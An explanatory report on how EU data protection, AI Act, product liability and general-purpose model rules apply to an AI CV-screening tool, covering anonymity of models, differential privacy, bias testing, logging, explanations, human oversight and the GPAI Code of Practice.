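Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice. Other models count as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly and the likelihood of someone obtaining them through queries are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data. The assessment must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used. It depends on the cost of an attack, the available technology and who has access, so a model that only a company's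 staff can use may need less testing than one that anybody can download. The developer has to document why it considers a model anonymous, and the authority judges each model separately.

The classification also affects what happens if the vendor trained its model unlawfully, for example on profiles copied from a networking site without a legal basis. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- The model still contains personal data and the vendor uses it. The authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
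- The model still contains personal data and an employer uses it. The authority should consider whether the employer made appropriate checks on the model's origins, including whether a court or authority had already found a breach.
- The vendor has made the model truly anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to operating the model if this involves no personal data, and the original breach should not affect the lawfulness of later uses.

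The last of these rules could let a company profit from data it had no right to use. But authorities can still punish the original breach, and can order the company to delete a dataset or even a model. The rule also gives developers a reason to remove personal data, though it would be worrying if authorities accepted claims of anonymity without testing them.

A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the opinion excludes sensitive data, automated decisions, impact assessments and the reuse of data for compatible purposes, all of which matter for hiring tools. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name, can be personal for the organisation that can reverse the code but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. By the same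 reasoning, a model might be personal data for the vendor, which still has the original CVs, but not for an employer.

### Membership inference and differential privacy

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models often give more confident predictions on examples they were trained on than on new ones, and the attacker looks for that difference. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model only on HIV patients, anyone who showed that a man's record was in the data would learn his diagnosis.

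These attacks are less useful to people who suspect that a company has trained on their data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr point out that convincing proof requires a known, low rate of false alarms. Establishing that rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the person's record, and outsiders can't retrain the model to find out.

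Differential privacy limits what any such attack can reveal, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S* and every such pair of datasets,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

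In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Developers usually meet these limits by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant's CV is in the data. The odds are 1 to 1. Whatever the attacker learns from the model can multiply these odds by at most e¹, or about 2.72, so the attacker's belief can rise to at most

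2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1) ≈ 73%

An attacker who starts at 1% can reach only about 2.7%. But the protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, an attacker who starts at 50% could reach more than 99.9%, which is almost no guarantee, although real attacks may fall well short of that limit. A vendor that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its ε therefore reveals very little about how strong the protection is.

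The guarantee also makes models less capable. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google found it roughly as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered about 11% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of similar size. The two were almost equal on yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage. The models differed in other ways too, so privacy may not explain the whole gap, but the pattern makes sense because limiting the influence of each record makes rare facts hard to learn.

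*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy most for groups with few examples in the training data. A vendor that uses it to protect applicants' privacy should therefore repeat its fairness tests afterwards.

### Testing for bias under Article 4a

Data minimisation encourages a vendor to delete sensitive information, but without it the vendor can't compare how its tool treats different groups. The GDPR makes such comparisons harder by generally banning the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a vendor can compare women with men under the ordinary rules. Comparing ethnic groups, or disabled and non-disabled applicants, requires an exception to the ban.

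Article 4a of the AI Act supplies one. It lets the provider of a high-risk system use special categories where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The provider must comply with the GDPR and meet six further conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
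3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Some of these safeguards make testing harder. Read literally, the fourth would stop a vendor from giving the data to a university or an independent laboratory, which might find problems that the vendor would prefer to overlook. The fifth may force the vendor to collect the data again after each major update. Article 4a also does not require anyone to supply the information, and applicants may be reluctant to tell a hiring company about a disability.

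The original exception, in Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Legislators argued that biased tools outside the high-risk list can also do harm, and gave the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences.

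Companies might use bias testing as an excuse to build up sensitive data. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), issued by the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle but asked for tighter limits. The Commission had proposed to allow processing that was "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" for the new users. The two bodies wanted strict necessity for everyone, and legislators agreed. Legislators also specified the kinds of bias that count and made clear that the extension creates no duty to test. The two bodies had also recommended confining the extension to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious", but legislators did not expressly do so.

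*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), published by the think tank CERRE, calls the extension a sound response to evidence of bias outside high-risk uses, and strict necessity an adequate limit. This argument is persuasive where a tool affects people's livelihoods or access to public services. The missing threshold matters more for a film recommendation system, because the company might collect data on viewers' sexual orientation to correct a fairly minor bias. Data protection authorities would have to prevent this by interpreting "strictly necessary" narrowly.

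### What ISO/IEC 27701 adds

ISO/IEC 27701 is the international management system standard for privacy. The first edition, from 2019, extended the information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001. Since the second edition of October 2025, an organisation can adopt ISO/IEC 27701 without ISO/IEC 27001. The standard has separate controls for those who decide how to use personal data and those who process it for others. These two roles correspond to the GDPR's controllers and processors.

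For the CV vendor, it adds detail on data protection, which ISO/IEC 42001 covers only briefly. The vendor would record its purposes and legal bases, set retention periods, write privacy terms into its contracts and have a procedure for applicants who ask to see or delete their data. An auditor could then check whether the vendor had followed that procedure.

The certificate has the same weakness as other management certificates. It can show that the vendor documented its legitimate interest, but not that a court would agree with the vendor's assessment. It also isn't a certification under Article 42 of the GDPR, which requires criteria that a data protection authority or the EDPB has approved. Even an Article 42 certification doesn't reduce a company's legal responsibility.

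### Fines and appeals

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The largest set of fines against an AI developer went to Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service for police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision, so it can't appeal under Dutch law. It has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it, which makes the money hard to collect. In the United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

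In the best-known case about training a language model, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The Italian authority also fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025.

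Meta won an early ruling on legitimate interest in May 2025, when a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop the company from training AI on public posts by its adult users. Meta had announced its plans and let users object. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it doesn't finally settle the question, but it suggests that a developer who gives notice and a real chance to opt out is in a much stronger position than one who collects data secretly.

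### The proposal to amend the GDPR

A separate proposal of November 2025, made alongside the AI Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and other data laws but is not yet law. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would apply only to organisations actually able to identify the person. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*, this change followed the Court's recent rulings on pseudonymised data but was abandoned after the EDPB and the Supervisor opposed it. The Council, which represents the member states, would instead ask the EDPB to clarify when data count as anonymous.

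The Commission also proposed an Article 88c, which would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and operate AI. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, slides on the negotiations, records that the EDPB and the Supervisor saw no need for it. The Council rejected the article in its April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council adopted a position, announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026), that brought the article back as Article 88bis. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position.

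Critics and supporters disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. In *AI*, a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, founder Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans" because companies' interests would generally override people's rights. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it more modestly, as writing into law a legal basis that developers already use but whose validity is disputed. Schrems's interpretation seems too strong, because the article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the balancing test. However, if that test stays the same, the article adds little, and companies would certainly cite it to argue that the balance favours them. Legislators could prevent this by stating in the article that all three legitimate-interest tests still apply in full.

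A further proposal would create an exception for sensitive data in AI training. In a note during the negotiations, the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" data, such as a disability that a few applicants mention in a set of thousands of CVs. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting the exception and Article 88c. A Council draft from early 2026 kept the structure of Article 22 on automated decisions, according to *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), a review by the digital-rights network EDRi.

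The European Parliament must agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. In October Rudl expected that position in February 2027, but members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* analyses. In December the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split within the EPP, the largest political group, had paused the talks. The CV vendor will probably have to choose its training data for December 2027 before it knows the outcome, and the safest course is to collect only data it could justify under the present law.

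## Who is answerable for what an AI system does?

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job, and its CV software misreads one of them. The applicant had set out her CV in two columns, the software read only the left one, and it ranked her 318th. The recruiter read the top 40 applications and rejected the rest. Almost everyone agrees that somebody should be accountable for this, but "accountable" can mean at least three things:

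- **Responsibility:** somebody had a duty beforehand, such as testing the software on unusual layouts.
- **Answerability:** somebody can explain what happened and show evidence of it.
- **Liability:** somebody bears the consequences, for example by paying compensation.

Responsibility, answerability and compensation do not always go together. The vendor may have put a named manager in charge of testing, and the employer may have complete records, yet the applicant may still receive no compensation. The AI Act is detailed about responsibility and fairly demanding about answerability, at least towards the authorities, but it leaves compensation to other laws.

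### Who has which duty

The vendor, as provider, has most of the duties under the Act, and the employer, as deployer, has some. The Act also requires an importer to verify that a foreign vendor has carried out the conformity assessment and written the technical documentation, and a distributor to check for the CE mark and the instructions. A vendor outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who must resign and tell the authorities if the vendor appears to be breaking the Act.

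Many vendors build on another company's model. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the vendor will get so that it can comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A small vendor may have little bargaining power with a large model developer, and the contract terms that the AI Office may recommend are voluntary.

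Under Article 25, other companies also become providers, with all a provider's duties, in three situations. A recruitment agency becomes the provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk tool, although a contract can leave the work of meeting those duties with the original vendor. An employer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to rank CVs when the developer's instructions clearly rule this out. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. Such a modification is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

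If the employer retrains the CV software on its own past recruits, it becomes the provider of the retrained version if the vendor had not planned for this change and the tool no longer meets the requirements on bias. The vendor stops being the provider of that version but must still cooperate. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, legislators specified in 2026 that this includes providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But a vendor does not have to provide this help if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. An employer that repurposes a chatbot could therefore take on a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

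If the vendor had included retraining in its original assessment, the retrained tool would not count as substantially modified, and the vendor would remain the provider. The vendor's advance planning can therefore affect who is responsible, so a buyer should ask about it before signing. The Commission planned guidelines on both substantial modification and the supply chain for 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

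### From a principle to a log entry

Logging is probably the clearest case of accountability becoming something an outsider can check. Article 12 turns part of the expert group's accountability requirement into a duty to build systems that record events automatically. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise it in use. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and the employer must do the same for the logs it controls.

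The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, defines an event as a change in a state or a set of circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. The vendor must choose which events to log based on the hazardous situations it has identified, and continually reassess that choice. The draft also makes ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, part of its requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 describes general logging capabilities, which the draft connects to the purposes in Article 12.

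Neither text prescribes a log for hiring tools. A useful entry for the misread CV might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of scoring | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 |
| Software version | 3.2, unchanged since its conformity assessment |
| Applicant | Code A-20417, with the name stored separately |
| Input | PDF with two columns; text found in one; warning issued |
| Output | Score 41 out of 100; rank 318 of 400 |
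| Human review | No recruiter opened the application |
| Decision | Recruiter R-07 rejected ranks 41 to 400 together, 15 March, 16:05 |

An investigator could tell from this entry that the software had not read the whole CV and that no person looked at it before the employer rejected the applicant. The entry also points to two failures by different companies. The vendor's software could not read the layout, and the employer ignored a warning.

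The entry doesn't show why the left column earned 41 points. It also can't reveal discrimination, which an investigator can usually detect only by comparing many entries and knowing which applicants were women. For the purposes of Article 12, the draft standard defines traceability more narrowly, as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A vendor could meet that definition with a log that is of little use to a rejected applicant.

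Six months may also be too short, because she may not suspect anything until a friend with a similar CV gets an interview a year later. Under the draft, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the vendor must keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Losing a job opportunity is arguably irreversible, since the employer has by then hired someone else. But data protection law limits how long companies can keep personal data. Replacing names with codes, as in the example, reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

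### What the applicant can find out

Article 13 requires the vendor to give the employer instructions for the tool. These must describe, "where applicable", the tool's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and how to collect and interpret the logs. The applicant has no right to see these instructions.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer using such a system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Legislators did not postpone Article 86 itself, but it depends on a high-risk classification that will apply to hiring tools only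 from December 2027. Until then, applicants will probably have to rely on the GDPR.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the GDPR entitles people subject to such automated decisions to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not, because most people could not understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the relevant authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

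The CV case shows why this kind of explanation is useful. Suppose the vendor runs the CV again with both columns readable, and the applicant scores 78 and ranks 22nd. She now knows that the recruiter would have read her CV if not for the error. If removing a two-year career gap from the faulty version raises her only from 318th to 290th, she also knows that the gap did not keep her out of the top 40. An employer that only listed "experience, qualifications and employment history" as the main elements of its decision would have told her almost nothing about why she ranked so low.

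The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Since the *SCHUFA* ruling, these can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. Article 86 covers decisions in which people play a larger part, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Together they leave few hiring decisions based on AI without a right to some explanation. The weakness is that Article 86 does not expressly require the employer to show what would have changed the outcome.

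International standards can help companies prepare explanations but don't specify how much to tell an applicant. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) sorts the information that different people may need about an AI system, its models and its data. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods for explaining a model's behaviour and when each is suitable. The European draft on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, so it will give an employer that only uses a tool limited help in answering applicants.

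### Assessing rights and reporting incidents

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how, when and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what specific risks it poses, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a market surveillance authority.

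Unlike a private employer, a city council that bought the CV software would have to carry out this assessment, although the risk to applicants is the same. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the council must stop, so it could report a serious risk, describe its complaints procedure and go ahead, unless an authority intervened. The assessment is still useful because it creates a dated record of what the council knew.

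Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

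These deadlines suit a sudden, visible failure, such as emergency-call software ranking an urgent call too low, so that the caller dies. They suit discrimination less well, even though a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident. A vendor can't tell from a single rejection that a tool marks women down, so it may not learn of the incident until it has studied months of results, and a vendor that avoids studying them may never have anything to report. The Commission's guidance could reduce this problem by specifying what patterns should prompt an investigation. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft that September, with a template for reports (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)).

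### Do human overseers catch biased recommendations?

Article 14 requires effective oversight, which depends on people resisting automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Hiring tools have no rule requiring two people to confirm a result, but for remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

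JTC 21's draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is further along than several of the committee's other drafts. DIN published it in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. SC 42 is preparing guidance on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, and ISO/IEC issued a draft of it in November 2025.

European Commission scientists have produced some of the most relevant evidence on whether oversight works. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with some of the participants, experts on fair AI and policymakers.

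The professionals were equally likely to follow the discriminatory AI and the fair one, according to the European Commission's summary. Their oversight therefore did not filter out discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, had earlier reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice.

A person can override a tool often and still oversee it badly. Suppose the CV software is right about 90 of 100 applicants, and a recruiter overrides 30% of its recommendations without being able to tell which are wrong. She corrects 3 of the 10 errors but reverses 27 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls from 90% to 66%. An employer that measured only how often she overrode the tool might conclude that she was overseeing it well.

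HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that found the opposite problem, too much deference. In each of four rounds, 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round, and in later rounds they saw simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. With no advice or neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

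Participants in this study were not choosing for a real employer, which may explain part of the difference from the European results. The candidates' equal credentials matter more, because they made following the AI look reasonable whichever candidate it preferred, so no single choice gave participants a reason to object. Bias in real hiring is also often hard to see in a single decision. A recruiter who sees one applicant at a time can notice a misread CV but will struggle to notice that women lose 3 points on average.

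Human oversight is therefore a sensible protection against visible errors but a weak one against bias, which people can detect only by examining the results for hundreds of applicants together. The final version of prEN 18229-3 could also require providers to test oversight before sale, by inserting known errors among correct recommendations and comparing how often recruiters override the wrong ones and the correct ones. Article 14 already requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a provider probably cannot know whether they can without such a test.

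### Who pays for the harm?

The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), is the EU's main law on compensation for harm from products. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly covers software, including AI. Companies that substantially modify a product can also be liable. The directive applies to products that enter the market from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules.

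A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the directive's recitals, this includes a product that lacks legally required logging. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

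These rules should help a patient whose AI-controlled insulin pump gives an overdose, but they do little for a rejected applicant. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Its recitals exclude claims based solely on discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, so the applicant would need another basis for her claim, as the table shows.

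| What goes wrong | Main legal route | Who would pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insulin pump gives an overdose | Product liability | Manufacturer | Proving a defect, though courts can presume one |
| Hiring software marks women down | Equality law | Employer | Finding facts that suggest discrimination |
| A vendor trains on CVs unlawfully | GDPR | Vendor | Proving damage |
| The tool is less accurate than promised | Contract | Vendor, to the employer | Applicants have no contract with the vendor |
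| The tool misreads a CV | GDPR or national negligence law | Uncertain | Proving a breach and valuing a lost chance |

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Many will miss the deadline. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Slovakia and Germany have since passed their laws, and Germany's new rules for apps, software and AI take effect on 9 December (Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). But Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) found in late November that Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not adopted theirs.

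The delay matters to injured people because they generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the state has put it into national law. They may be able to sue the state for being late, but that is slower and less certain. Bulgaria's draft would avoid part of the problem by applying retroactively.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. It would not have created a new right to compensation. The Commission said the law would help, for example, people discriminated against by AI in recruitment. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw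 no prospect of agreement.

Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act already cover the main dangers, and that legislators should see how these laws work before adding another. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that the withdrawal would create legal uncertainty for companies and victims and benefit large technology companies. Claims based on fault now depend on 27 national systems, which differ considerably. For example, French courts can compensate someone for losing a chance, while German negligence law generally does not cover purely financial loss.

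For discrimination by an employer, the gap is smaller than critics suggest, because equality law already shifts the burden of proof once the applicant presents facts that point to discrimination. Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a refusal to give any information can count as evidence. Article 86 will help by giving applicants an explanation, but it will not give them other applicants' results, which they would need for a statistical comparison.

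The gap is wider for claims against the vendor. The vendor may have caused the problem and usually holds the best evidence, but it has no contract with the applicant, and equality law is aimed mainly at the employer. The withdrawn proposal would have let a court order the vendor to disclose its records. Legislators could restore that power without reviving the rest, and the AI Act already requires vendors to keep most of the relevant documents.

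Even with better access to evidence, the applicant with the two-column CV might not win compensation. Nobody discriminated against her, and a court would struggle to value an interview she might not have got. She would probably gain more from a right to have a person read her application properly while the job was still open. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, and extending it to every hiring decision that relies on a high-risk tool would cost employers little.

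## What rules apply to general-purpose AI models?

The language model inside a CV tool can usually also translate contracts, write poems and find flaws in computer code. Its developer may never have thought about recruitment. The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which works badly for a model with no particular purpose. The developer can't assess the risks of every possible use, and the vendor that chooses one use can't see how the developer trained the model.

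The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, so legislators added one. The European Parliament describes the resulting law as regulating AI systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. In the hiring example, the developer has duties for the model, and the vendor still has all its duties for the tool.

### Duties for all models, and extra ones for the most capable

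Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The duties took effect in August 2025, but providers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

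Article 55 covers models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

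A model falls under Article 55 if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

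training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. One with 70 billion parameters and the same data needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

The proxy is useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and an outdated one could stay above it. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, and lets the provider of a model above it argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold. The experts who drafted the detailed safety rules said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed the rules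 would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

The CV vendor will almost never count as a provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adjusting a large model on a few hundred thousand CVs uses a tiny fraction of that.

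### The Code of Practice

There is no harmonised standard for meeting Articles 53 and 55, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. The Commission instead refers providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups.

The **transparency chapter** turns the documentation duties into a form, which shows which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The provider must keep each version of the form for ten years and normally answer a company's request within 14 days. The CV vendor could find out what kinds of data the developer used, to help with its own documentation. The public has no right to request this information, but the Code encourages providers to consider publishing some of it.

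The **copyright chapter** requires signatories to have a written copyright policy. When collecting text from the web, they must respect machine-readable signals that rights holders use to refuse use of their work. They must also reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works, and give rights holders a contact point for complaints. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final version added a requirement that open-source models come with a warning against infringing uses. Following this chapter shows that a provider has the policy Article 53 requires, but doesn't prove that it has obeyed copyright law.

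The **safety and security chapter** is the longest and is relevant only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces its ten commitments online. The provider first writes a framework for managing systemic risks. For each model, it identifies the risks, develops risk scenarios, runs evaluations and estimates how serious the risks are. It then compares them with its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. It must send the AI Office a report on this work before releasing the model.

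As under Article 9, the company decides what is acceptable. A provider need not follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. The exemption is sensible, since a thief would gain little, but each advance in open models reduces the number of closed models that the commitment protects.

### Who is responsible inside the company?

Commitment 8 addresses failures of risk management that happen because everyone assumes it is someone else's job. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities and gives an arrangement that is presumed sufficient under the Code.

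| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
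| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | Internal auditors, with outside ones where appropriate |

If a model under test reaches the internet when it should not, the head of research, who owns the risk, has to stop the test and deal with the consequences. The chief risk officer should notice if the head of research decides to carry on because a release is due. An auditor later examines whether the test environment was ever adequate and reports to the board, which can demand changes. If the chief risk officer were also the auditor, they would be checking their own decisions.

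The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment as lawyers interpret a statute, from its wording, context and purpose. It focuses on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification, and it draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with implementation priorities and a detailed checklist. The company has to describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility for risk, so the AI Office can compare that description with what happened in an incident.

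People with these responsibilities can do little without resources, so Measure 8.2 requires that they have staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. An outsider can check resources much more easily than culture, because it is possible to establish whether a risk team had the computing power to run its tests, while almost any company can describe its culture favourably in a presentation.

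### What a signature is worth

The Code gives no presumption of conformity because the Act reserves that effect for listed harmonised standards. Article 55 lets providers "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance, but under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence. The Commission once had the power to give a code general validity across the EU. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Omnibus removed that power on the ground that codes have limited legal effect, so the Code binds only its signatories.

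A signatory still benefits because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. It therefore knows in advance which evidence the AI Office expects. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin (in *GPAI Code of Practice*) expect that signatories may also face fewer audits and easier information requests. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must justify its own way of meeting them.

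The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* showed these positions in September 2026:

| Position | Companies and organisations |
|---|---|
| Signed in full (21) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Aleph Alpha, WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
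| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others |

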